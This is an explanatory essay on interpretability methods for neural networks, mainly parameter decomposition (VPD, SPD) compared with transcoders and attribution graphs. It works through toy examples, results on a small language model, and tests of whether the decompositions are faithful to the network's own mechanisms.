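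The importance penalty alone does not favor splitting a merged subcomponent into its two circuits. An input that uses either circuit needs one subcomponent, whether the circuits are merged or separate. The paper gives a theoretical example with 64 rank-one circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide, where just one circuit is active at a time. Groups of eight circuits share the same source or target neurons, so each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix. A decomposition into eight subcomponents could therefore have an importance penalty no higher than a decomposition into all 64 circuits.

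Something similar seems to have happened in practice. Some VPD decompositions contained subcomponents with two unrelated functions, one when the input's dot product with the subcomponent's read direction was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

The frequency loss penalizes merging circuits into one piece. Suppose eight circuits are each needed on 127 tokens in a batch, always with an importance of 1 and never two on the same token. If each circuit has its own piece, each use adds log₂(128) = 7 to the loss. A merged piece is needed on all 1,016 tokens, so each use adds log₂(1,017), or about 10. The importance loss is the same in both cases.

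The researchers say this penalty worked well enough, but they aren't confident it is the best choice. It closes one loophole in using rank as a measure of simplicity, and there may be others. The researchers have no general measure of how simple a computation is.

### Grouping subcomponents into components

Each subcomponent is a rank-one part of a single matrix, but a mechanism may span several matrices or have a rank above one. The last step is therefore to group subcomponents into full components. This was easy in SPD's toy networks, where the researchers could see which subcomponents belonged together, but language models require a grouping procedure.

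VPD's procedure merges subcomponents that tend to be causally important on the same tokens. It starts with every subcomponent on its own, merges groups step by step, and stops when the total description is shortest. Merging shortens the description because a group can be listed as one item. Picking out one of 10,000 subcomponents takes about 13 bits, so three that always occur together would take about 40 bits listed separately but only about 13 as a group. Larger groups are more complex, and a setting called α, which was not carefully tuned, controls how heavily the procedure penalizes this complexity.

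One example in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* is a component for left angle brackets. It includes one subcomponent from the value matrix of one attention layer and two from the value matrix of the next. All three seem to matter mainly on "<" and its variants. Another component has four subcomponents, which respond to left angle brackets but also to left curly braces, opening quotation marks and the start of links.

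The procedure compares importances only at the same token position, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts work at different positions. An induction head, for example, is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps predict that the text will continue the same way. Its query part works at the current token and its key part at an earlier one, so their importances may never coincide.

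Grouping subcomponents after training also makes the tests stricter than necessary. If two subcomponents belong to one component, only removals that scale both by the same amount matter. VPD scales them independently during training because the groups haven't been formed yet. The researchers suggest that grouping during training could give shorter descriptions, but they don't know how much difference it would make.

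They rarely used the groups, because most subcomponents made sense individually. Interpreting subcomponents individually works for mechanisms of rank one, but in a component of higher rank, each subcomponent may mean very little on its own. For example, many other sets of 50 subcomponents would add up to the toy network's output matrix and serve as well as the 50 that were found.

### A language model in 9,972 pieces

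The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on The Pile, a large public text dataset. They decomposed four attention matrices and two MLP matrices in each layer, leaving the embedding and unembedding matrices whole. The 24 decomposed matrices have about 28 million weights in total.

VPD had 38,912 subcomponents to work with but used only about a quarter of them. The rest had an average causal importance of less than one in a million. At each token position the model needed 205 subcomponents on average, or 2.1% of those in use:

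| Layer | Available | In use | Needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The per-token count of 205 includes every subcomponent with an importance above zero, however small, and averages eight or nine per matrix. Each subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers to write down in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so all 205 take between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, compared with 28 million for the full matrices. That is a large reduction if the 205 subcomponents account for the output.

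Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, so their ranks sum to at most 18,432. Only about half that many subcomponents are in use. If the matrices are close to full rank, as trained matrices usually are, many of their directions must lie in the Δ pieces or in subcomponents that the model almost never needs. A single matrix could still have more than 768 subcomponents in use, as one would expect if it worked on many features in superposition, but these totals don't show whether any matrix does.

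## One small network decomposed both ways

The three feature directions in a plane make a network small enough to decompose by hand. Let *W* be the 2×3 matrix whose columns are the unit vectors *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃* at 120 degrees, and let the network compute

*y* = ReLU(*WᵀWx*).

*W* stores the three feature values in the hidden vector *h* = *Wx*, and *Wᵀ* reads them out. The inputs *e₁* = (1, 0, 0), *e₂* = (0, 1, 0) and *e₃* = (0, 0, 1) each have one feature set to 1.

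### Three latents and three pieces

An activation decomposition works only with *h*. When one feature is on at a time, *h* always lies on one of three rays, in the directions *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃*. A sparse autoencoder with three latents and no biases can reconstruct every such vector exactly:

*z* = ReLU(*Wᵀh*), *ĥ* = *Wz*.

For *h* = *w₁*, the latents are (1, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is *w₁*. When features 1 and 2 are on together, the latents are (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the reconstruction has the right direction but half the right length. Two latents would be too few because latents can't be negative, so two of them can only produce vectors between their directions, and the three rays never all fit there.

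A weight decomposition splits each matrix into three rank-one pieces, although the matrices have rank two:

*W* = *w₁e₁ᵀ* + *w₂e₂ᵀ* + *w₃e₃ᵀ*, *Wᵀ* = *e₁w₁ᵀ* + *e₂w₂ᵀ* + *e₃w₃ᵀ*.

On input *e₁*, pieces 2 and 3 of *W* read zero, so removing them changes nothing. The readout is less obvious, because all three of its pieces read something from *w₁*. Piece 1 writes 1, and pieces 2 and 3 write −1/2 each. If we multiply pieces 2 and 3 by any masks *m₂* and *m₃* between 0 and 1, the values before the ReLU are

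(1, −*m₂*/2, −*m₃*/2),

and the output is always (1, 0, 0). Pieces 2 and 3 therefore have a causal importance of 0 on this input, and piece 1 has an importance of 1.

So far the two decompositions agree. Braun and colleagues point out that the directions these pieces write to the hidden layer are themselves a set of more directions than dimensions, like the columns of a dictionary. The agreement breaks down when all the features are on:

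| Features on | Hidden vector | Output | Active latents | Pieces of *W* needed | Pieces of *Wᵀ* needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | *w₁* | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | −*w₃* | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the hidden vector is zero, so no latent is active, but all three pieces of *W* are needed because their contributions cancel. Removing only piece 3 would leave *w₁* + *w₂* and change the output to (1/2, 1/2, 0). In the middle row, the network gets the feature values wrong, and the weight decomposition correctly reproduces the mistake.

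Singular value decomposition splits *W* into two pieces, which write to perpendicular directions *u₁* and *u₂*. Removing the piece that writes to *u* lowers the output for input *e_c* from 1 to 1 − (*u·w_c*)², so the output stays the same only if *w_c* is perpendicular to *u*. Suppose *w₁* is perpendicular to *u₁*, so it lies along *u₂*. Neither *w₂* nor *w₃* is parallel or perpendicular to *w₁*, so the outputs for *e₂* and *e₃* each depend on both pieces. Whichever pair of perpendicular directions one chooses, at most one of the three outputs can depend on only one piece.

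### The trained toy networks

Braun and colleagues, using APD, and Bushnaq and colleagues, using SPD, decomposed networks that had more features and also biases. The biases matter because some of the interference is positive. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, each direction has a dot product of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. A ReLU alone doesn't remove the 0.31, but a ReLU with a bias of −0.31 on each readout does. The unneeded readout pieces can then be removed in any combination, as in the triangle. Both teams left the biases undecomposed and treated them as a separate component that is active on every input.

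Both methods found one component for each column of *W*, but APD's components were too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that interference contributed to this, because each component may have learned a little of the others' columns to reproduce the noise in the network's output. They also think interference made APD so brittle in two dimensions.

These comparisons use the columns of *W* as the correct answer. The removal argument above is the evidence that the columns are the network's mechanisms, and it is convincing for a network this simple.

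### Adding an identity map

Now pass the hidden vector through a 2×2 identity matrix *I*, with no ReLU before the readout:

*y* = ReLU(*Wᵀ I W x*).

The output stays the same. The vectors before and after the identity map are identical, so a dictionary trained at either point finds the same three directions. A transcoder could replace the identity map with three latents, each reading and writing one of these directions, and make no error when one feature is on.

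The weights of the identity map don't split this way. The natural attempt uses a rule that Shi and colleagues give for *n* unit vectors in *m* dimensions: when their total squared overlap is as small as possible, *WWᵀ* = (*n*/*m*)*I*. For the triangle, this gives

*I* = (2/3)*w₁w₁ᵀ* + (2/3)*w₂w₂ᵀ* + (2/3)*w₃w₃ᵀ*.

Given *w₁*, the three pieces write (2/3)*w₁*, −(1/3)*w₂* and −(1/3)*w₃*. These add up to *w₁*, because *w₂* + *w₃* = −*w₁*. Removing pieces 2 and 3 leaves only (2/3)*w₁*, so the network outputs 2/3 instead of 1. The ReLU discarded the negative contributions of pieces 2 and 3 in the readout, but here they contribute a third of the output. Dropping the factor of 2/3 would correct the output for single features, but the pieces would then sum to 3/2 times the identity.

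No other set of three pieces works either. Suppose *I* = *A₁* + *A₂* + *A₃*, and each piece matters only when its own feature is on. When only feature 1 is on, the hidden vector is *w₁*, so *A₂w₁* must be zero. For the same reason, *A₂w₃* must be zero. Every vector in the plane is a combination of *w₁* and *w₃*, so *A₂* must be the zero matrix. The same reasoning applies to *A₁* and *A₃*, so all three are zero and can't sum to the identity.

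This proof requires the hidden vector to stay exactly the same, whereas SPD compares only final outputs, and the last ReLU can hide a change in the hidden vector. The rank-two matrices

*A_c* = (4/3)*w_c w_cᵀ* − (1/3)*I*

exploit this. They sum to the identity, and when one feature is on, removing any combination of the other two pieces leaves the output unchanged. Inputs with two features on close the loophole. With features 1 and 2 on, the hidden vector is −*w₃* and the output is (1/2, 1/2, 0), which no other hidden vector produces. *A₃* would therefore have to map −*w₃* to zero, and so *w₃* as well. But when feature 3 is on alone, *A₃* has to pass *w₃* on without help from the other pieces. This contradiction rules out any set of three pieces, whatever their rank.

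The identity map is therefore best kept as one component of rank two. One can also split it into two rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. In one such split, feature 1 uses only the first piece and feature 2 uses only the second, but feature 3 uses both.

The two subcomponents that SPD found for the identity map in the five-feature network are one such pair. Bushnaq and colleagues also tested a network with 40 features in ten dimensions, where SPD found 40 columns and ten subcomponents for the identity map. The columns had the right directions in both networks, and their lengths were 0.992 times the true values in the five-feature network and 1.031 times in the 40-feature network. SPD couldn't have returned the identity map as a single subcomponent because its subcomponents have rank one. The researchers interpret the two or ten subcomponents as one component, and the proof above supports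 that interpretation.

### Features and mechanisms

A network's features are the things it represents, and its mechanisms are the computations it performs. The network with the identity map has three features at each point in its hidden layer. It has three storage mechanisms in *W* and three readout mechanisms in *Wᵀ*, but only one mechanism between them, which treats all the features alike. So even a correct count of features doesn't determine the number of mechanisms.

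Braun and colleagues describe parameter components as steps in a network's algorithm. They suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. By this definition, the pieces of *W* correspond to three features, but the identity map corresponds to none because it is needed whichever feature is on. The definition is less circular than one based on what a larger network would do. It also counts a property as a feature only if some part of the network processes it separately.

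They use a larger linear map to explain why dictionaries can keep growing. A transcoder trained on such a map could keep adding narrower latents, which would reduce its reconstruction and sparsity losses. Adding weight components wouldn't help in the same way, because they must still sum to the original matrix. Such maps are common in real transformers, since an attention head's value and output matrices have no nonlinear step between them. A list of what the map does to each feature can still be useful, as long as its length isn't taken as the number of mechanisms.

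### Days of the week on a circle

The counts are harder to settle when a feature has more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A location might split into latitude and longitude, but a circle doesn't split this way because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other.

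In practice, irreducibility is a matter of degree. One test from Engels and colleagues finds the thin band across the plane that contains the most points. The best band contains two of seven evenly spaced points (29%) but two of the triangle's three (67%), so the triangle looks more like a set of separate features. But if its features always had the value 1 and never occurred together, we couldn't tell from the hidden vectors alone whether they were three features or one feature with three values.

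Dictionaries tend to split a circle among many latents. Two latents could span the circle's plane, but both would usually have to be active, so the sparsity penalty favours many latents that each cover a small part. Engels and colleagues recovered the circles by grouping latents with similar directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on synthetic mixtures of curved shapes. A compact group of latents captured each shape best when about four latents were active per input. With fewer or more, the shapes were spread over unrelated or redundant latents. Finding seven weekday latents is therefore weak evidence that the network has seven weekday features.

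Suppose a network computed "tomorrow" by rotating the circle by a seventh of a turn. One rank-two matrix would do this for every day. As with the identity map, the matrix would have no separate piece for each day, because a piece for Monday would have to map the other six days' vectors to zero, and those vectors already span the plane. With a dictionary of one latent per day, the same computation would look like seven rules, such as "Monday becomes Tuesday". Braun and colleagues expect parameter decomposition to handle multidimensional mechanisms but left this to future work.

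At least one language model works out months using ordinary addition instead of a rotation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied part of its internal state from "6+8=" into a question about months, it tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. The same 28 neurons in one MLP layer helped with months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. A circular representation of the answer appeared reliably only some layers later.

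The circle is still relevant. Engels and colleagues moved the representation of a day or month to another position on its circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that token. We can read from the circle which day or month the model is working with, but not how the model does the arithmetic.

It is also unclear whether the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day's representation towards the previous and next day, as if the circle represented time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but those for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. Moving a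 representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also moved representations around the circle in an early layer and found that the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. The scores for weekday names account for only part of this step pattern. Weekdays are themselves discrete, so a continuous property such as colour might give a different result.

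## Whether the parts are the network's own mechanisms

A decomposition can reproduce a network's output exactly and still misrepresent how the network computes it. For example, two tiny networks can both return the absolute value of *x*, the first by computing ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) and the second by computing 2 ReLU(*x*) − *x*. Comparing their outputs can't distinguish them, but removing the neuron ReLU(*x*) can. For *x* = 3, the output falls from 3 to 0 in the first network and to −3 in the second.

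Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a decomposition computes the output in the way the network does. Researchers working on attribution graphs and parameter decomposition test it by changing activations or weights and comparing the results. Ameisen and colleagues define it as the extent to which the original network and its replacement respond alike to changes in activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* defines it in terms of weights. On any input, every set of weight components that includes the causally important ones must be enough to compute the output.

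Both definitions require strong evidence. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a scale from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. Claims near the top require intervening on the feature and measuring how behaviour changes. A latent that people can describe well may still rank low, because the network might not use it.

For the weights, let *Sₓ* be the set of components that matter on input *x*. The requirement is that

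*f*(*x* | components in *S*) ≈ *f*(*x* | all the weights), for every set *S* that contains *Sₓ*.

A weaker check is to keep only the components in *Sₓ* and look at the output, which tests one setting of the weights per input. The strict check covers a whole region of settings, including ones where some components are only partly removed. About 205 of VPD's 9,972 subcomponents are needed per token, so even without partial removals there are roughly 2⁹⁷⁶⁷ combinations of the others to test.

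Passing such a test would not prove that a decomposition is the only correct one. The two-dimensional identity map splits into two rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and all of them pass if both pieces count as important. A footnote in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

### A lookup table made of weights

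The strict requirement is meant to exclude decompositions that amount to a list of memorised answers. One such decomposition has a low-rank component θₓ for every data point *x*, which makes the network give the right output on *x* and has a causal importance of 1 on *x* and 0 on everything else. One last component contains the rest of the original weights and has an importance of 0 everywhere. The components add up to the original weights, the network needs only one of them per input, and the reconstruction is perfect, but writing down the memorised answers doesn't require looking inside the network.

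A single matrix is enough to show this. Let the network be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that it returns its input, and let the data be *x₁* = (1, 0) and *x₂* = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so the matrix *y xᵀ*, where *y* is the network's output on *x*, gives the right answer for that data point. The components are θ₁ = *x₁x₁ᵀ*, θ₂ = *x₂x₂ᵀ* and the remainder θ₃ = *I* − θ₁ − θ₂. Here is what they do on *x₁*, where only θ₁ is supposed to matter:

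| Components kept | Output on *x₁* |
| --- | --- |
| θ₁ | (1, 0) |
| θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ | (1, 0) |
| θ₁ and θ₂ | (1.36, 0.48) |
| θ₁ and θ₃ | (0.64, −0.48) |

The supposedly unused components θ₂ and θ₃ cancel each other, so removing both has no effect. But removing only one gives the wrong output, so the decomposition fails the strict test. More data makes the failure worse. With 1,000 inputs spread evenly over all directions, keeping every invented component and dropping the remainder would make the output about 500 times too long.

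The test works here because the two inputs overlap. If the data contained only (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two components would add up to the identity and pass. The range of inputs therefore limits how much a decomposition can be trusted.

The same requirement allows researchers to combine explanations. Suppose the components in *S₁* explain the output on *x₁* and those in *S₂* explain it on *x₂*. The union of *S₁* and *S₂* contains both sets, so it must give approximately the right output on both inputs. This fails for the lookup table, where θ₁ explains *x₁* and θ₂ explains *x₂*, but together they give the wrong output on both inputs. In principle, researchers could merge explanations of single predictions into an account of bracket closing or pronouns, and continue towards an account of the whole network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* leaves open whether its decomposition is robust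 enough for that.

### A larger class of functions

A transcoder usually has many more latents than the MLP it replaces has neurons, and it often uses a different nonlinear function. It can therefore represent functions that the MLP could not represent with any weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* objects that, with this much freedom, the transcoder may learn to produce the MLP's outputs in a different way. Choosing an architecture that avoids this would require knowing the form of the network's computation in advance, which the method was meant to discover.

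Parameter decomposition does not have this problem in the same way. Any combination of its components is a set of weights that the original architecture could have had, and the masked network still uses the original attention and neurons. (One qualification is that the masks differ from token to token, whereas an ordinary transformer applies the same weights at every position.)

I would not put much weight on this advantage alone, though, since the lookup table above stays within the original architecture too.

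The removal test excludes it. The objection also shows only that a transcoder may compute the output differently from the network, so experiments are needed to find out whether one does.

One such experiment used the 67-million-parameter model that VPD decomposed. The researchers replaced all four MLPs with transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output. When each transcoder received the original network's activations, as in training, the best set raised the loss by only 0.18. The loss rose by about 3 when the transcoders instead received activations that earlier transcoders had altered. A faithful copy of an MLP should do about equally well in both cases, so these transcoders had probably learned to compensate for one another's errors. Ameisen and colleagues trained their cross-layer transcoders to match each MLP's output, which leaves less room for such compensation, so the result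 does not directly apply to them.

### Perturbing the network

Error terms guarantee that the local replacement model matches the original on the prompt it was built for, so the match can't show whether the two use the same mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues test this by perturbing the network along a latent's direction, measuring how later latents and the output change, and comparing these changes with the ones the attribution graph implies.

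In the invented example with four sources, the graph implies that the target latent, whose threshold is 1, turns off without latent A. Suppose a researcher subtracts what A writes from the original network's residual stream, and the target still receives an input of 4. Then something the graph does not show must be keeping the target on in the original network.

Across prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects generally agreed qualitatively with their graphs, with some deviations. This is decent support for a claim such as "the latents for 'Digital' promote an answer starting with D", but weaker support for the exact size of an edge or for the claim that a graph contains everything important.

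The local replacement model can deviate from the original network because a transcoder may respond to a perturbation differently from the MLP it replaced. The original network's attention patterns can also shift, while the local replacement model keeps them fixed. A mismatch in one layer changes the input to the next, so the deviation can grow as the perturbation passes through more layers.

The error terms also make the local model inaccurate under perturbation, because it treats them as constants. In the earlier example, the true output was (5, 1) and the reconstruction was (4, 1.5), so the error term was (1, −0.5). If a perturbation changes the true output to (3, 1) and the reconstruction to (3, 1.5), the local model adds the old error term to the new reconstruction and gets (4, 1) instead of (3, 1). The computation missing from the reconstruction depends on the input, but a graph can't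 show this because error nodes have no incoming edges.

In the extreme case of a transcoder with no latents, perturbations would have no effect through the local model's MLPs. A single perturbation would therefore reveal a failure that comparing outputs can't detect.

VPD treats its own leftovers, the Δ pieces, more strictly, since the network is supposed to work without them.

### Worst-case removals in a language model

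Perturbation experiments test the latents and strengths that researchers choose, while a worst-case search can find failures that nobody thought to look for. In the VPD evaluation, each search started from scratch on a batch of 128 sequences of 512 tokens and ran for up to 320 steps.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
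| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, random removals in a random selection of the matrices gave about 0.24, and setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gave 67.2.

A divergence of 0.83 means that the altered model gives tokens about 44% of their original probability, on a geometric average weighted by the original model's predictions. This is a substantial loss, though the model's text after 20 steps is not complete nonsense. After 320 steps, the model is no longer useful. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so a divergence of 40.2 means that the altered model concentrates its probability on the wrong tokens.

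By the strict definition, then, the decomposition is not faithful, because removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents destroys the output. The adversarial training did help, since the decomposition from a control run without it did worse, especially when the masks removed most of each unneeded subcomponent. But training used only three search steps per batch, carrying the masks over from one batch to the next, so it is not surprising that a much longer search finds weaknesses.

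### When complete robustness asks too much

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that an unlimited search can line up the interference from inactive circuits and make even a correct decomposition fail. It would therefore be wrong to require a divergence near zero no matter how many steps the search runs.

Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add 0.001 or −0.001 to an output score, with random signs. Their total is typically about 0.1, since the sum of random contributions grows with the square root of their number. The correct decomposition here has exactly one component per circuit. But a search can remove the 5,000 or so circuits with negative contributions, which raises the total to about 5. The decomposition could pass only by marking thousands of inactive circuits as important, which would make it useless as a short description. The problem gets worse with scale, because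 the worst-case total grows in proportion to the number of circuits, while the typical total grows more slowly.

To fix this in evaluation, the researchers restrict the search to one removal strength per subcomponent for the whole batch. Each token's causal importances still limit how much the search can remove there. Strengths that line up the noise on one token will usually leave it random on the next, so a search that succeeds on a whole batch has probably found a recurring fault.

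This makes the figure of 40.2 harder to excuse. The search had to use the same choices for 65,536 tokens, and noise alone seems unlikely to explain such a large effect. The researchers suspect that much greater robustness is possible, perhaps with better search methods.

How much robustness is enough remains unsettled. One suggestion is to ask which removals people would want to make, and on which inputs. For example, someone might remove the subcomponents that matter in biology texts to erase some of a model's knowledge of biology. Removing that set is very unlikely to make the noise line up on an unrelated input, and if it did, the damage would be limited to that input. A fault that recurs across inputs, however, could spoil the edited model's behaviour on many unrelated inputs.

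This approach makes faithfulness a matter of degree. The inactive circuits affect the output slightly, so leaving them out makes an explanation a little less faithful but much shorter. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, but it means there is no fixed score at which a decomposition passes.

### Pieces of weights as nodes

Attribution graphs do not have to use transcoder latents. Their nodes can also be VPD's subcomponents, each at a particular token position. If a subcomponent *c* reads direction *v_c*, its activation is *a_c* = *v_c·h*, where *h* is the input to its weight matrix. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is

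attr(*s* → *t*) = *g_s* × *a_s* × (∂*a_t*/∂*a_s*)*

where *g_s* is the source's causal importance. The derivative measures how much a small change in the source's activation would change the target's. The asterisk means that the calculation blocks gradients at every other subcomponent, so that the edge includes only direct effects. These may still skip layers.

For example, an activation of 2, an importance of 1 and a derivative of 0.5 give an edge of 1. If the importance is 0, the edge is 0, however strong the activation. This matters in superposition, where many subcomponents respond to an input without having much effect on the final output.

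A transcoder edge is also an activation times a measure of influence. That influence is exact for the prompt because the local replacement model is linear between latents. VPD's derivative passes through the network's real nonlinear steps, including attention, so its graph can include the matrices that determine where a head attends. However, its edges are accurate only for small changes.

The inaccuracy can be large when a head already puts almost all of its attention on one token. Suppose it gives 99% of its attention to one of two tokens, and a key subcomponent contributes 5 to that token's score. The gradient of the attention with respect to the score is then only 0.0099, so the gradient-based estimate of the subcomponent's contribution to the attention is about 0.05. But removing the subcomponent would lower the attention from 0.99 to 0.40.

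### Six pieces or 150

On the prompt "The princess lost her crown.", the language model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Hundreds of subcomponents are active, but most are irrelevant to this prediction. To find the relevant ones, the researchers left the subcomponents unchanged and learned new causal importances, with a penalty for each subcomponent kept and a reward for predicting "her".

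They did this in two ways. One used the importances directly as masks, which amounts to removing all the unimportant subcomponents together. The other used random masks and a four-step search for the worst ones. They then tested both results under all three kinds of masking:

| Masks used for pruning | Subcomponents kept | "Her" with importances as masks | "Her" with random masks | "Her" with worst-case masks |
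| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importances only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and worst-case | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The graph with six nodes is easy to read. Four of the nodes, two subcomponents in the first MLP and two in the last attention layer, form a path from "princess" that carries the information that the word is female. The other two, in the third MLP, respond to the verb "lost" and promote an object pronoun.

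These paths correspond almost exactly to the most strongly weighted paths in the 150-node graph, so the pruning did not create them. Removing the last subcomponent of the "princess" path from the original model changes its top prediction to "his". The same six subcomponents also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess", with a probability of 0.895 under simple masking but only 0.275 under random masking.

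It would be a mistake to treat the six subcomponents as the whole computation. They raise the probability of "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that would predict other words. Simple masking removes those competing parts too, so the model still predicts "her". Worst-case masking can restore some of them without whatever normally suppresses them, and the prediction then collapses. Random masks can't replace the search for worst-case masks. When the researchers pruned a graph with random masks alone, it had 14 subcomponents and its prediction collapsed in the same way.

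The probability of 0.895 is a warning sign because it is well above the original 0.586. Part of the excess arises because the training objective rewards a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the original. The larger graph overshoots even further under simple masking. It does much better under the search, but its probability of 0.443 is still below 0.586, so it is missing something too. A search of more than four steps might lower that probability further.

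On the matching prompt about a prince, the model predicts "his" with a probability of 0.512, and pruning with the search keeps 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 in the princess graph, 95 reappear at the same positions. These include the ones that respond to "lost" but not the ones that carry the female attribute. Simple masking again finds six subcomponents. Running the princess prompt with only those six produces "his", which suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun by default.

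A second task gives a more direct comparison with the original model. Given "<u,v", the original model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the subcomponents through which the second attention layer writes its output at "v" lowers this to 0.015. Removing them from a pruned graph of 158 subcomponents leaves the probability near 1.000 under simple masking but lowers it to 0.021 under worst-case masking, so only the worst-case test reveals the original model's dependence on them.

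*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that the same problem probably affects much of the earlier work that finds circuits with learned masks, since those masks also remove everything unneeded at once. Ameisen and colleagues instead prune their graphs by estimated influence, not by removal, so their completeness scores don't show whether a pruned graph would pass this kind of test.

### Attributions and computations

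Even a graph that passed every removal test would not fully explain the prediction. VPD's attribution graphs record only how strongly one node influenced another on one prompt. They don't specify what each node does with its inputs, as a runnable computational graph would, so computing anything from them requires the original model.

The edges of an attribution graph at a single input don't determine which function the network uses. For example, when *a* and *b* are both 1, the functions *a* + *b* − 1 and ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) have the same value and the same derivatives, so their attribution graphs are identical. But only the function with the ReLU computes an AND. When both inputs are 0, it returns 0, while the other returns −1.

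A transcoder graph is closer to something one could run, because the full graph and the thresholds are enough to recompute the active latents. However, they reproduce the local replacement model, with its fixed attention and constant error terms, rather than the original network. VPD's nodes are parts of the original weights, but its edges leave out the rule that combines them.

To supply that rule, researchers would have to describe how subcomponents interact inside the MLP's neurons, where many subcomponents can feed into the same nonlinear function. A preliminary analysis in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that these interactions may be simpler than the worst case. The paper speculates that training favours simpler interactions, because it is hard to remove many subcomponents freely if they all interact, but it calls the evidence far from definitive.

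## Computation spread across heads and layers

Nothing in training confines each computation to one layer or one attention head. All the MLPs write to the same residual stream, so several of them can contribute to one feature. The heads in a layer add their outputs together, so several of them can perform one computation jointly. When a computation is spread out like this, a method that analyzes one layer or head at a time finds only parts of it.

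### One feature over several layers

Suppose three MLPs in a row respond to text about basketball. Layer 4 adds one unit of a "basketball" direction to the residual stream, and layers 5 and 6 add half a unit each, so later layers read a value of 2. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP, so each of the three layers needs its own basketball latent, and the attribution graph has three nodes for one feature. If each copy also reads what the earlier ones wrote, an edge connects every pair. Ten such layers would give 10 copies and 45 edges.

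A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs only one latent, which reads the stream at layer 4 and writes 1, 1/2 and 1/2 to the outputs of the three MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues chose this design because it greatly simplifies the graphs. Their sparsity penalty is also lower for one merged latent than for three separate ones. With its constants λ and *c* set to 1, the penalty is 0.84 for the merged latent and about 1.69 for the three.

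However, training can also reward merging when the layers do different things. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a Boolean toy network whose true computation is known. In this network, a CLT can rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits, which match the network's behaviour but hide its intermediate steps.

An even smaller invented network is enough to see why. It has three inputs, *p*, *q* and *r*, each 0 or 1. The first MLP computes *m* = *p* AND *q*, and the second computes *n* = *m* AND *r*. A faithful account has a latent for *m* in layer 1 and a latent for *n* in layer 2. But a CLT can do everything with two latents in layer 1:

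- One fires when all three inputs are 1. It writes *m* to the first MLP's output and *n* to the second's.
- The other fires when *p* and *q* are 1 and *r* is 0. It writes only *m*.

These latents reproduce both MLPs exactly on all eight inputs, and they are never active together. When all the inputs are 1, the loss is 1.52 for the faithful account and 0.89 for the shortcut. On every other input the losses are equal. The shortcut therefore has the lower loss overall, and its graph goes directly from *p*, *q* and *r* to *n*, as if the network never used *m*.

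We can detect the shortcut by intervening between the layers. If we subtract *m* from the original network's stream after the first MLP, the second MLP can no longer combine *m* with *r*, and *n* disappears. In the CLT, the latent in layer 1 still writes *n*. Switching off that whole latent would be a weaker test, because it removes both *m* and *n*, so *n* falls as the graph predicts.

It is harder to tell how often this happens in language models, because nobody knows the true steps of their computation. Ordinary transcoders can't take this particular shortcut, but they bring back the repeated copies.

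Each VPD subcomponent belongs to one matrix, so no subcomponent of the first MLP can write directly to the second MLP's output. A feature built up over three layers therefore takes at least three subcomponents, and someone has to work out that they belong together.

### Where to look and what to move

An attention head does two separate things. To decide where to look, it compares the current token with each earlier one (and with itself). If *x* is the stream vector at the current token and *x′* the one at an earlier token, the attention score is

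*xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x′*

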